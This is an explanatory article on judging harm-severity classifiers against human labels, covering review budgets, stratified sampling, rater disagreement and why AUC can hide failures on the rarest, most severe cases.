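# Scoring safety classifiers by agreement with human judgment on the most severe cases

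## What severity classifiers do and why errors at the top cost most

A severity classifier is a model that grades or scores how harmful an item is, such as a chatbot conversation, a language model's output, a social media post or an incident report. Companies use these classifiers because companies have far more material than people can read, and their staff act mainly on the items with the worst scores. Evaluators test a classifier by comparing its scores with reference labels, which are human judgments of how severe the same items are.

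Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations in a day, ten of them severe. A classifier scores them all, but reviewers only have time to read the 100 with the highest scores. That limit is the review budget, the number of items people can examine in a given period. The reviewers find seven of the ten severe conversations. The other 93 they read were harmless or mild, and each took a few minutes. Nobody reads the remaining 9,900, which include the other three severe conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag conversations and accounts, and trained staff read the flagged material in context, then dismiss it, lower its priority or escalate it.

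### Labels, grades and scores

A yes-or-no classifier labels each item harmful or harmless. Most moderation models for AI systems still work this way, according to *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the policy used to label their training data determines where the line falls. If a classifier labels both a death threat and an insult harmful, a reviewer can't tell from the labels that the threat should be read first.

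Graded classifiers sort cases into ordered levels. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude using a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Among other things, they graded "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation leads the user into false beliefs. Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected is mild on that scale, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) includes a grader with levels from 0 (negligible) to 3 (high), and instructions to assess first how likely the harm is and then how bad it would be.

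A continuous score can, in principle, give every item its own rank. The FlexGuard model outputs a score from 0 to 100, with a written rubric for each 20-point band. A platform then sets its cut-off at 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one, or 60 for a loose one.

Many yes-or-no classifiers also produce a probability that an item is unsafe. This probability measures confidence that the item breaks a rule, not how bad the breach is, so sorting by it may not put the worst items first. An obvious slur might get 0.99 and a veiled plan to hurt someone 0.6. Ding and colleagues found some evidence of this problem when they took the "unsafe" probabilities of existing moderators and chose a new cut-off for each of three definitions of harm. Even with the new cut-offs, the moderator Qwen3Guard's F1 score on user prompts (one figure that combines misses and false alarms) fell by 19.2% between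 the strict definition and the loose one, which counts only the two worst of five tiers as harmful. Some of that fall is probably arithmetic, because F1 tends to drop as the harmful class gets rarer, and harmful items make up half of the test set under the strict definition but a quarter under the loose one.

### Three uses of the output

The first use of a severity classifier is to fill a review queue. Meta orders its queue by three factors: how severe the possible harm is, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Before that, its reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, many of them about mild or harmless content. Only the order of the scores matters in a queue, so doubling every score would not change which items reviewers read or in what sequence. The more serious error is ranking a severe item below the point where reviewers stop. A false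 alarm uses up reading time and takes a place in the queue that a worse item could have had.

The second use is to trigger an action at a threshold, where the value of the score matters as well as the order. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that combined a threshold with a queue. The system could remove a post itself when it was nearly certain of a violation, and it sent less certain cases to human reviewers in order of priority. False alarms do much more harm when they trigger an action, because a user can wrongly lose a post or an account, or the police can go to the wrong home.

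Misses at a threshold can be worse still. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in British Columbia, according to AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). OpenAI's automated system had detected the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company banned it after human reviewers examined it. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had decided the account did not meet its threshold for a referral to the police. Plaintiffs claim that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police; OpenAI denies this, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In both versions, the classifier detected the account, but people set and applied the threshold for referral. Ranking cases well does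 not settle where to set such a threshold. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account under its revised criteria, and promised periodic reviews of the automated thresholds too.

The third use is counting, because platforms want to know how common severe harm is. Facebook (2019) argued that prevalence, the concentration of violating material, best captures people's exposure to it. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, which would come to about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Some errors that matter in a queue don't affect a count, since three misses and three false alarms leave the total unchanged. But a small, consistent lean in one direction can distort it. A classifier that wrongly graded one non-severe conversation in a thousand as severe would produce a rate of about 0.1% from its mistakes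 alone, more than the whole rate in the study. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* likewise warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers for psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking.

This makes the validation in *Who's in Charge?* less reassuring. Over 95% of the classifier's grades fell within one level of the human grade. But on a four-level scale, that test allows the classifier to grade a severe conversation as moderate or a moderate one as severe, and either error changes the count of severe conversations.

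### Why the worst cases weigh so much

Severe cases are rare, so ordinary accuracy is nearly useless for judging a classifier. If 10 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, a classifier that marks every conversation harmless is right 99.9% of the time but misses all 10.

The cases also differ enormously in how bad they are. What people mean by "more severe" is the subject of Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, who interviewed 52 people, 40 of them experts and mostly from content moderation and platform policy. Each participant sorted 20 categories of content by severity and explained the choices aloud. From the explanations the researchers drew four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that shape how severe any of them is:

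- **Perspective:** whether one thinks of the person causing the harm, a viewer or the target. Participants usually thought the target suffered most.
- **Intent:** whether the harm looks deliberate. For mild content, such as a parent's bath-time photo, many participants let a benign intent excuse the act; for physical harm they tended to look at the impact.
- **Agency:** whether the person harmed had a choice.
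- **Experience:** what the person judging has lived through.
- **Scale:** how many people suffer, or how many attackers take part.
- **Urgency:** how quickly someone must respond.
- **Vulnerability:** how exposed the victim is. Most participants placed direct harm to individual children above coordinated attacks on many adults.
- **Sphere:** whether the harm happens in public or in private. Participants disagreed about which is worse.

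How often a kind of harm occurs did not affect how severe participants considered it. Spam, for example, is very common, but they considered it mild. Scheuerman and colleagues compare prioritizing harms to police dispatch, where operators answer a shooting before the far more numerous minor calls rather than taking calls in order.

A severity score combines all of these dimensions into one number, so two conversations can get the same score for unrelated reasons, and raters who weigh the dimensions differently will rank the conversations differently. Some dimensions may not be visible in the text. OpenAI notes that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across conversations.

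A companion survey measured how much worse one harm is than another, which the interviews did not. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,696 people in eight countries how large a fine different kinds of post deserved and how much Facebook should spend to remove each one at once. Participants could type any number. When the researchers ranked the 66 kinds of content from mildest to worst, the average answers rose exponentially in every country, following *y* = *Ae*<sup>*kx*</sup>, where *x* is the rank and *k* is the growth rate. For the United States, *k* was 0.029. On that curve, severity doubles about every 24 ranks, and the gap between the two worst kinds of content is more than six times the gap between the two mildest.

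American participants rated child exploitation imagery almost 15 times as severe as clickbait and similar "engagement abuse". When the same people rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale, the ratio was only 1.88. A scale with a maximum compresses differences among the most severe cases, and a classifier with four grades has the same limitation. The survey measures opinions about categories of social media posts, so the figure of 15 is not an estimate for chatbot conversations. The more useful finding is that perceived severity rose steeply in all eight countries, even though they disagreed about how to rank the content.

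Such a ratio does not mean that correct decisions on mild items can make up for an error on a severe one. Fifteen correct decisions about clickbait do not help the child in the one image that the classifier missed, but an average over all items lets them offset that error.

### The basic measures

The table defines the measures evaluators use most. Unless otherwise noted, its figures come from the example of 10,000 conversations. "Truly severe" means severe according to the reference labels.

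| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all items that are truly severe | 10 of 10,000, or 0.1% |
| Recall | Share of the truly severe items that the selection contains | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| Precision | Share of the selected items that are truly severe | 7 of 100, or 7% |
| False positive rate | Share of the non-severe items that end up in the selection | 93 of 9,990, or 0.93% |
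| ROC curve | Plot of recall against false positive rate as the cut-off moves down the list | Reading 100 conversations gives the point 0.93% across, 70% up |
| AUC | Area under the ROC curve; equals the probability that a randomly chosen severe item scores above a randomly chosen non-severe one | There are 99,900 such pairs; if the severe item scores higher in 94,905, AUC is 0.95 |
| Rank correlation | Agreement between two orderings of the same items, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | Ten conversations form 45 pairs; if the classifier reverses one neighbouring pair, Kendall's version gives (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96 |
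| Calibration | Match between the probabilities or grades a classifier states and the rates or grades humans find | Of 50 conversations with a stated 10% chance of being severe, about five are |

When the selection is the *k* items with the highest scores, recall and precision are called recall at *k* and precision at *k*. The first four rows show how a low base rate can make a good false positive rate misleading. The rate is below 1%, yet 93 of the 100 conversations reviewers see are false alarms, because non-severe conversations outnumber severe ones by 999 to one. The drawback of AUC is that it summarizes the whole ordering, while a deployment works at one review budget, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out in a study of scores that send doubtful AI answers to human review.

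### Two different tops

"The top" can mean the items that humans judge most severe (ten conversations in the example) or the items with the highest classifier scores (the 100 that reviewers read). Seven conversations are in both sets.

To measure recall, an evaluator starts with the conversations people rated most severe and looks up the classifier's score for each. This reveals the three severe conversations the classifier missed, which would be roughly 1,500 places down its list at an AUC of 0.95. An evaluator who instead asks people to label the classifier's highest-scoring conversations will find the 93 false alarms and can calculate precision, but won't find the three misses.

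Daily work produces labels in the second direction only, because reviewers judge the items in their queue. At Meta, those judgments go back into training the system. Social media users can at least report a bad post that the classifier scored low, but a private conversation with a chatbot often has no second person to report it. To find misses, someone has to label items that the classifier scored low, which is discouraging work when severe cases are this rare. If the reviewers in the example drew 1,000 conversations at random from the 9,900 unread ones, they would have about a 73% chance of finding none of the three.

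## Collecting human judgments that can order the worst cases

Labelling a random sample of conversations mostly fails to capture severe cases. If raters read 500 of the 10,000 conversations in the example at random, they have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten severe ones. Severe cases are scarce even in rougher material. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, collected five ratings for each of 107,620 online comments, and only 1% of the comments had a median rating of "extremely toxic". Labelling only the conversations that the classifier scores highest finds more of the severe cases, but none that the classifier missed.

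### A stratified sample

A stratified sample avoids both problems. The evaluator divides the conversations into bands (strata) by classifier score, then draws at random within each band, at a different rate for each. For the 10,000 conversations, a workable plan might look like this:

| Rank by classifier score | Conversations | Labelled | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
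| 101–2,000 | 1,900 | 475 | 1 in 4 |
| 2,001–10,000 | 8,000 | 200 | 1 in 40 |

If the three missed conversations are near rank 1,500, this plan has about a 58% chance of catching at least one of them. If raters spread the same 675 labels evenly over the 9,900 unread conversations, the chance would be 19%.

The evaluator has to record each item's chance of selection. Each labelled conversation from the middle band represents four conversations and each one from the bottom band represents forty, so any estimate for the whole day has to weight them accordingly. Without these weights, the estimated share of severe conversations would be about 1%, ten times the true rate.

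Every band needs some chance of selection, and a sparse sample of the bottom band gives only weak reassurance. If another ten severe conversations were in that band, the 200 labels would miss all ten about 78% of the time. User reports, keyword searches or a second classifier that misses different cases can point to low-scoring conversations that deserve heavier sampling. These sources should define extra bands with known sampling rates, because hand-picked conversations have no known chance of selection.

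### How the disempowerment study validated its classifier

For the validation in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues started from conversations on which Claude users had left feedback, ran initial classifiers over them and kept those in English. They then stratified the conversations by predicted severity and oversampled those predicted to be severe. One person graded 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 classifications. Three scales covered the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and four covered aggravating factors such as vulnerability and emotional attachment. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

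| Model | Exact match | Within one level | Off by two levels or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.29% (260) | 96.29% (337) | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.71% (265) | 90.29% (316) | 34 |

Sonnet matched the human grade slightly more often, but the researchers chose Opus because it made fewer large errors.

Within-one accuracy counts a moderate grade as correct for a severe conversation, so a classifier could score 100% with zero recall on severe cases. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except severe. Exact match is stricter, but it also pools all four grades, so neither figure measures how many of the human's severe grades the classifier matched.

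The sample is also effectively smaller than 350, because the seven grades for each conversation are not independent. And with only one human rater, we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with the first more than 74% of the time.

Misses could also occur before Opus graded anything. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened the 1.5 million conversations in the main study and passed only 7.35% of them to Opus. To test this screener, Sharma and colleagues ran both Haiku and the full classifiers on 5,000 conversations. Haiku had removed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. Because this test compared one model with another, the 12% does not include severe conversations that both models missed.

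### Grades, pairs and best-worst choices

Most studies ask raters to grade each item in the sample. Grading takes one judgment per item, and a written rubric can define what each grade means. But raters find it hard to use a scale consistently, both from person to person and from one day to the next, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) point out in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. A short scale also produces ties. With four levels, all ten severe conversations in the example would get the same grade.

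Alternatively, raters can compare two conversations and say which is worse. This makes them choose between conversations that would otherwise get the same grade, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten conversations to 4,950 for 100 and almost 50 million for 10,000.

For example, three raters might compare every pair among four conversations, A to D. Each cell shows the number of raters who thought the row's conversation was worse than the column's.

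| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Total out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 | – | 2 | 4 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

Sorting by total votes gives the order A, B, C, D. But two of the three raters thought B worse than A, two thought C worse than B, and all three thought A worse than C, so the majority judgments form a cycle. Counting only who won each pair would leave A, B and C tied with two wins each. Counting votes puts A first because its win over C was unanimous. An evaluator should therefore be confident that D is the mildest of the four and much less confident that A is worse than B. When raters have compared only some of the pairs, evaluators often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength *s* and sets the probability that item *i* beats item *j* at *s<sub>i</sub>*/(*s<sub>i</sub>* +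 *s<sub>j</sub>*).

Circular judgments can also increase the number of comparisons needed. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, note that ordering *n* items takes on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons if choices are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), but may take on the order of *n*<sup>2</sup> if they are not. Earlier research on search results found that preferences were generally transitive. Severity judgments may be less so, because a rater can judge one pair by the physical danger and the next by the victim's age.

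Best-worst scaling gets more out of each reading. A rater sees four items and picks the most and the least severe. Those two answers settle five of the six pairs, as *Ruddit* (2021) explains; only the order of the two middle items stays open. *Ruddit* used the method to score how offensive Reddit comments are. The usual score for an item appears in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which collected 718 such comparisons to measure how intense a piece of praise is:

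score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown

If raters saw a conversation eight times and called it the worst five times and the mildest once, it would score (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found this method more reliable than rating scales for judging the intensity of sentiment.

Comparisons help to order the worst cases only when raters compare bad cases with each other, which rarely happens if severe cases are rare and the evaluator fills the sets of four at random. With ten severe conversations in 10,000, each severe conversation would share only about 0.3% of its sets with another severe one. Raters would pick each of the ten as the worst in nearly every set, so all ten would score close to 1. Random pairs have the same problem.

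Comparisons also don't measure absolute severity, since even on a day with no severe conversations, one conversation still ranks as the worst. An evaluator who wants to count severe cases needs grades as well.

### Pairwise severity in practice

Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, ran a competition on judging the severity of toxic comments that closed in January 2022. Entrants scored about 14,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and the organizers compared the scores with human rankings of pairs, according to SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, a notice on a San José State University blog. Pairs were appealing because an absolute toxicity label is often hard to assign, a difficulty that *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) also raises in its comparison of language models on the competition's data. But according to the notice, "the middle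 matters as much as the extremes". That goal is reasonable for a general toxicity score but wrong for a review queue, where reviewers may never reach the middle.

In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) applied pairwise comparison to a queue of patient messages. The task in their benchmark, PMR-Bench, is to choose the more urgent of two messages. They preferred pairs to fixed categories partly because clinicians and hospitals differ on what counts as urgent. The benchmark has 1,569 messages: 1,121 from a Reddit forum where clinicians answer questions, 388 from a US hospital and 60 that experts wrote for the benchmark.

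For the Reddit and hospital messages, a language model inferred one of six urgency levels from each clinician's written reply, so clinicians did not compare any pairs themselves. For example, if the reply told the patient to go to the emergency department, the message became Level 1. The researchers then paired messages with different levels. They had a language model check each test pair under two prompts and kept only pairs where it agreed with the label and found the answer clear. This filtering makes the labels cleaner but removes close calls, which a real inbox contains.

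Clinicians judged pairs directly only for the 60 written messages, which were split into two inboxes of 30 (435 pairs each). They could not declare a tie. Two annotators judged the same 20 pairs and agreed on 17, for a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Twenty pairs is very little evidence of how reliable the whole set is. The researchers sorted each inbox by how often clinicians judged a message the more urgent of a pair, then divided the list into six equal levels. A "Level 1" message is therefore one of the five most urgent in its inbox of 30 and may not be an emergency.

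The results also show that pairs are harder to order when they are close in severity. On the written messages, the model with the best overall accuracy correctly ordered 93% of pairs at least four levels apart, but only 60% of pairs less than two levels apart, where guessing would give 50%. Severe conversations are all close to one another in severity, so ordering them depends almost entirely on close pairs.

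### What disagreement between raters can mean

Two raters can disagree on every grade and still agree on the order. If one grades three conversations 1, 2 and 3 and the other grades them 3, 4 and 5, they rank the conversations identically, but a measure of agreement between their grades would be very low.

Something like this seems to have happened in *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of how language models handle disability. Four people with experience of disability rated the harmfulness of 175 prompts from 1 to 5. They also graded three aspects of each prompt's severity (how quickly someone must respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person) as mild, moderate or severe. Agreement on the severity grades was moderate, with an alpha between 0.43 and 0.56, and the alpha for harmfulness was 0.63. One rater's median harmfulness rating was 2 and another's was 4, yet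 the raters put the twelve categories of harm in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

That last figure supports a severity ranking less than it seems to. It comes from the harmfulness ratings and compares categories of 10 to 32 prompts each, so much of the disagreement over single prompts averages out. The raters might agree that erasing disabled people is generally worse than giving them poorer service, but still disagree about which prompt is the worst.

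Harsh and lenient raters have little effect on the order if everyone grades every item. If two raters each grade a different half, the harsher rater's items will fill the top of the list. Evaluators who have to divide the work should assign items at random and also have all raters grade a shared set, which shows how each person uses the scale.

The way evaluators combine ratings also affects which comments rank as most severe. Kumar and colleagues considered both the median and the maximum of a comment's five ratings. A comment rated 0, 0, 1, 4 and 4 has a median of 1 and a maximum of 4, so it is nearly harmless by the first rule and extremely toxic by the second. The maximum suits a service that wants to examine anything a reasonable person finds alarming, but it lets one careless rating put a comment at the top of the ranking. Evaluators should keep the individual ratings, because they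 can't be recovered from the median or the maximum.

Differences between groups of raters can be systematic. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) separates two abilities that a severity scale requires: discrimination, which is giving violating items higher scores than acceptable ones, and ordering, which is using the scale so that each step up makes a violation more likely. A rater who gives 0 to most acceptable items and scatters violations randomly between 1 and 4 discriminates well, but their 4s mean no more than their 1s, which is a serious fault when the scores are used to order the top of a list.

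Mishra and colleagues tested groups of raters who scored the harm in AI-generated images from 0 to 4. When trained raters who followed written guidelines supplied the reference scores, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters did worst on ordering, though they discriminated about as well as others. When the rest of the crowd supplied the reference scores, groups of Black raters did worst on both measures. So a group's apparent skill depended on whose judgment the researchers treated as correct. The rest of the crowd may be missing harms that Black raters see, and the researchers warn against using their measures to exclude groups. An evaluator who reports that a classifier "agrees with humans" should say which humans, and check whether the worst cases change when a different group supplies the labels.

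### A second round for the top

Assessors can find the worst cases by grading every item, then put those cases in order by comparing them with each other. Clarke and colleagues developed this approach for search results. In one of their test questions, about foods high in iron, assessors had given the top grade to 55 passages. All were reasonable answers, but some were plainly better when compared side by side. The method uses grades to narrow the pool, then uses comparisons only to find and order the top five. The remaining items stay grouped by grade.

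The second round should include every conversation that at least one rater graded severe. A stricter rule, such as requiring a majority, would drop cases on which raters disagree before anyone reviews them again. If 20 conversations qualify, they form 190 pairs, and having three raters each compare every pair would take 570 judgments. The raters should not see the classifier's scores or the earlier grades.

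Re-examining only the items on which the classifier and the human label disagree saves time, but it inflates the classifier's results. Reviewers will change some of those labels to match the classifier, and they won't re-examine the items on which the classifier and the label agree but are both wrong.

*DisaBench* shows how much can depend on the person who settles disagreements between raters. In a second task, two raters labelled each of 525 model responses harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 143. A fifth person decided those cases and called 57 of them harmful. The share of harmful responses was 17.5% among the cases on which the raters had agreed and 23.6% among all 525. The overall share could have ranged from 12.8%, if the fifth person had called every disputed response safe, to 40%, if they had called every one harmful. That person knew how to probe AI systems for failures but had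 no lived experience of disability, and flagged fewer of the subtle harms. Kim and colleagues recommend using several adjudicators so that researchers can measure how reliable the final decisions are.

### The human ceiling

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that an individual rater often disagrees with the majority, so even a person would not score perfectly against a majority label. A classifier's score means little until the evaluator knows the human ceiling, which is the level of agreement between human raters.

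To compute it, the evaluator leaves out one rater at a time and compares that rater with the others. Otherwise, the rater's own vote would count towards the answer they are trying to match. The evaluator then compares the classifier with the remaining raters in the same way. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) turns this into a statistical test that a model passes if it does better than at least half of the human raters, after an allowance for the model being cheaper.

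Suppose three raters each pick the three worst of ten conversations. Rater 1 picks A, B and C; rater 2 picks A, B and D; rater 3 picks A, C and E. The classifier's top three are A, B and F. The table gives the average share of picks in common with the two remaining raters.

| Rater left out | That rater's overlap | Classifier's overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Rater 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
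| Rater 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.56 |

An overlap of 0.56 is at least as good as these raters achieve with one another, though it is well below a perfect 1. Calling the raters' own agreement a "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a classifier can beat a typical rater. Omar and colleagues found that, in many of the cases where a model passed their test, replacing a person with the model increased agreement.

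The choice of measure can decide the result. In one use of Calderon's test, *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) leaves out each of three raters in turn and counts a win for the model when its score is closer than the left-out rater's to the average of the other two. If two raters grade a conversation severe (3), one grades it mild (1), and the classifier calls it moderate (2), the classifier wins all three comparisons without recognizing the conversation as severe. For the worst cases, the evaluator should compute the ceiling with a measure that focuses on them, and use the same measure, items and weights for the classifier.

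Calderon's test needs the same people to label every item, which is hard to arrange in a large project. The version by Omar and colleagues needs at least three labels per item, from any mix of people. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a panel of human labels for each, replaces one label with the model's and recalculates alpha. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.50, the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.45, and the model passes if alpha stays above that limit in at least 95% of the resamples. Language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because the raters then agree too little for a model to preserve their agreement.

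They also found that about 100 items are often enough when measuring agreement over a whole dataset. But a random 100 of the 10,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a severe case. Estimating a ceiling for the severe cases therefore requires several raters for each conversation in the highest-scoring band, and for any severe ones found lower down.

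## What AUC and whole-list agreement show, and what they hide

Evaluators usually summarize a classifier's agreement with human labels in one figure for the whole list. That figure is often AUC for yes-or-no labels, and more likely weighted kappa or a rank correlation for grades or a full ordering. These measures pool every item, so two classifiers can get the same figure and still score the worst cases very differently.

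### AUC as a count of pairs

To draw a ROC curve, an evaluator goes down the classifier's list from the highest score to the lowest. Each severe conversation moves the curve up a step, and each non-severe one moves it a step to the right. Suppose a list of five runs severe, non-severe, severe, non-severe, non-severe. Each step up is 1/2, because there are two severe conversations, and each step right is 1/3, because there are three non-severe ones. The area under the curve is made up of three columns, one for each step right, with heights of 1/2, 1 and 1, so it is (1/2 + 1 + 1)/3, or 5/6.

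The height of a column is the share of severe conversations that rank above that non-severe one. Adding up the columns therefore counts the pairs that the classifier put in the right order, here five out of six. If no scores are tied, the general formula is:

AUC = pairs in which the severe item scores higher / (severe items × non-severe items)

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that AUC is the Mann–Whitney *U* statistic divided by the number of pairs. The *U* statistic is a standard way to compare two groups.

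AUC weights every pair equally. In the example of 10,000 conversations, each of the 99,900 pairs is worth about 0.00001, whether its non-severe conversation is at rank 1 or rank 5,000.

Suppose two classifiers score those 10,000 conversations. Classifier 1 puts the ten severe ones at ranks 101 to 110. Each has 100 non-severe conversations above it, so 1,000 pairs are in the wrong order. Classifier 2 puts nine severe conversations at ranks 1 to 9 and the tenth at rank 1,010. Only the tenth has non-severe conversations above it, but it has 1,000 of them, so again 1,000 pairs are in the wrong order. Both classifiers have an AUC of 1 − 1,000/99,900, or 0.990.

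| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the severe conversations | 101–110 | 1–9 and 1,010 |
| AUC | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Recall at 100 | 0% | 90% |
| Precision at 100 | 0% | 9% |
| Partial AUC up to a 1% false positive rate, raw | 0 | 0.009 |
| The same, standardised | 0.497 | 0.950 |
| Average precision | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Reviewers who read 100 conversations a day would find none of the severe ones with classifier 1 and nine with classifier 2. If they could read 110, they would find all ten with classifier 1 and still only nine with classifier 2. AUC averages recall over every possible false positive rate, and the two classifiers have the same average.

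Classifier 1's AUC is so high because most of the pairs are easy. The classifier ranks 9,890 non-severe conversations below all ten severe ones, and the pairs these form with the severe ones make up 99% of the total. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in *FairPOT*, a paper on the fairness of risk scores, that in medicine and other high-stakes uses, a model can likewise get a high AUC from the middle of the list and fail to separate the cases at the top.

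### Partial AUC

Partial AUC counts the area only up to a chosen false positive rate. A limit of 1% covers about 100 of the 9,990 non-severe conversations, which is close to the review budget. Classifier 1 has zero area up to that limit, because its recall stays at zero until the 100th false alarm, at a false positive rate of 1.001%. Classifier 2 has a recall of 0.9 throughout, so its area is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009.

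The largest possible raw area equals the width of the interval, as the documentation of the statistics program MedCalc explains. A perfect classifier would therefore score 0.01 here, so 0.009 is close to the maximum. It also means that raw areas for different limits can't be compared. One remedy is to divide by the width, as Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) do in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-Unlabeled Data*. The result is the average recall over the interval, which is 0 for classifier 1 and 0.9 for classifier 2.

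The other common remedy comes from McClish (1989), who rescaled the area so that random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1:

standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (*A* − *m*)/(*M* − *m*)]

Here *A* is the raw area, *M* is the maximum area, which equals the false positive limit *f*, and *m* is the area expected from random ordering, which equals *f*²/2. With *f* at 0.01, *m* is 0.00005, and the formula gives 0.497 for classifier 1 and 0.950 for classifier 2. The scikit-learn library returns this version when a user sets a maximum false positive rate, so a figure near 0.5 from it can mean that the classifier found no severe cases within the limit.

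The result depends heavily on the limit, which has to be based on the review budget. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, used a limit of 10% in simulations and could separate classifiers that full AUC could not. In the example, both classifiers score 0.947 at that limit, which again hides the difference between them. Ten percent of the non-severe conversations is 999, ten times what the reviewers can read.

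Some papers use the name for a different quantity. Liu and colleagues restrict the calculation to the highest-scoring share of items, because a doctor can more easily choose "the top 10% of patients" than a false positive rate. They count a pair only if both items are in that share. For the top 1% of the 10,000 conversations, classifier 2 gets a perfect 1.0, although it missed a severe conversation. A classifier that ranked one severe conversation first and the other nine last would also get 1.0. This version measures order within the queue, so it is not a substitute for recall.

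Van Calster and colleagues object to partial AUC altogether. They argue that a tolerable false positive rate depends on the base rate and on recall, so a fixed limit has no basis in decision theory. They also argue that cutting off the curve mixes a statistical question with a question about how much each kind of error matters. Their objection is weaker for a review queue, where the limit comes from the number of conversations people can read. But an evaluator who knows that number can report recall at 100 instead, which is easier to explain.

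### Precision–recall curves and average precision

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves down the list. Average precision summarizes the curve. The evaluator notes the precision at the rank of each severe conversation and takes the mean:

average precision = (1/*S*) × Σ *i*/*r<sub>i</sub>*

*S* is the number of severe conversations, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the rank of the *i*-th severe conversation on the classifier's list. For classifier 1, the precisions run from 1/101 and 2/102 to 10/110, with a mean of 0.051. For classifier 2, nine of the precisions are 1 and the last is 10/1,010, so the mean is 0.901.

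AUC limits average precision to a range, but that range can be very wide. *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs* gives a formula for the highest and lowest area under the precision–recall curve at a given AUC. With ten severe conversations in 10,000 and an AUC of 0.990, average precision can be anywhere from about 0.048 to 0.901. One of the two classifiers is near the bottom of this range, and the other is near the top.

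Evaluators should also say how they computed the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), because common programs give different values. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* examines this problem. If a program plotted only the points where classifier 2 reaches a severe conversation and joined them with straight lines, it would report 0.95 instead of 0.90.

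The bigger difficulty is that average precision depends on the base rate. Random ordering gives an AUC of 0.5 on any data, but its average precision roughly equals the share of severe items, which is 0.001 here. Classifier 1's average precision of 0.05 is about fifty times better than chance, but the classifier is still useless to someone who reads 100 conversations. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, points out that a perfect classifier has an average precision of 1 at any base rate. Rarity makes a high average precision harder to reach, but not impossible.

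This matters for the stratified samples that severity labelling requires. Suppose an evaluator keeps all ten severe conversations but only every tenth non-severe one. Classifier 1 now ranks about ten non-severe conversations above the severe ones, instead of 100. Its AUC is still 0.990, but its average precision rises from 0.05 to 0.33 even though the classifier hasn't improved. The evaluator has to apply the sampling weights to estimate average precision for the whole day.

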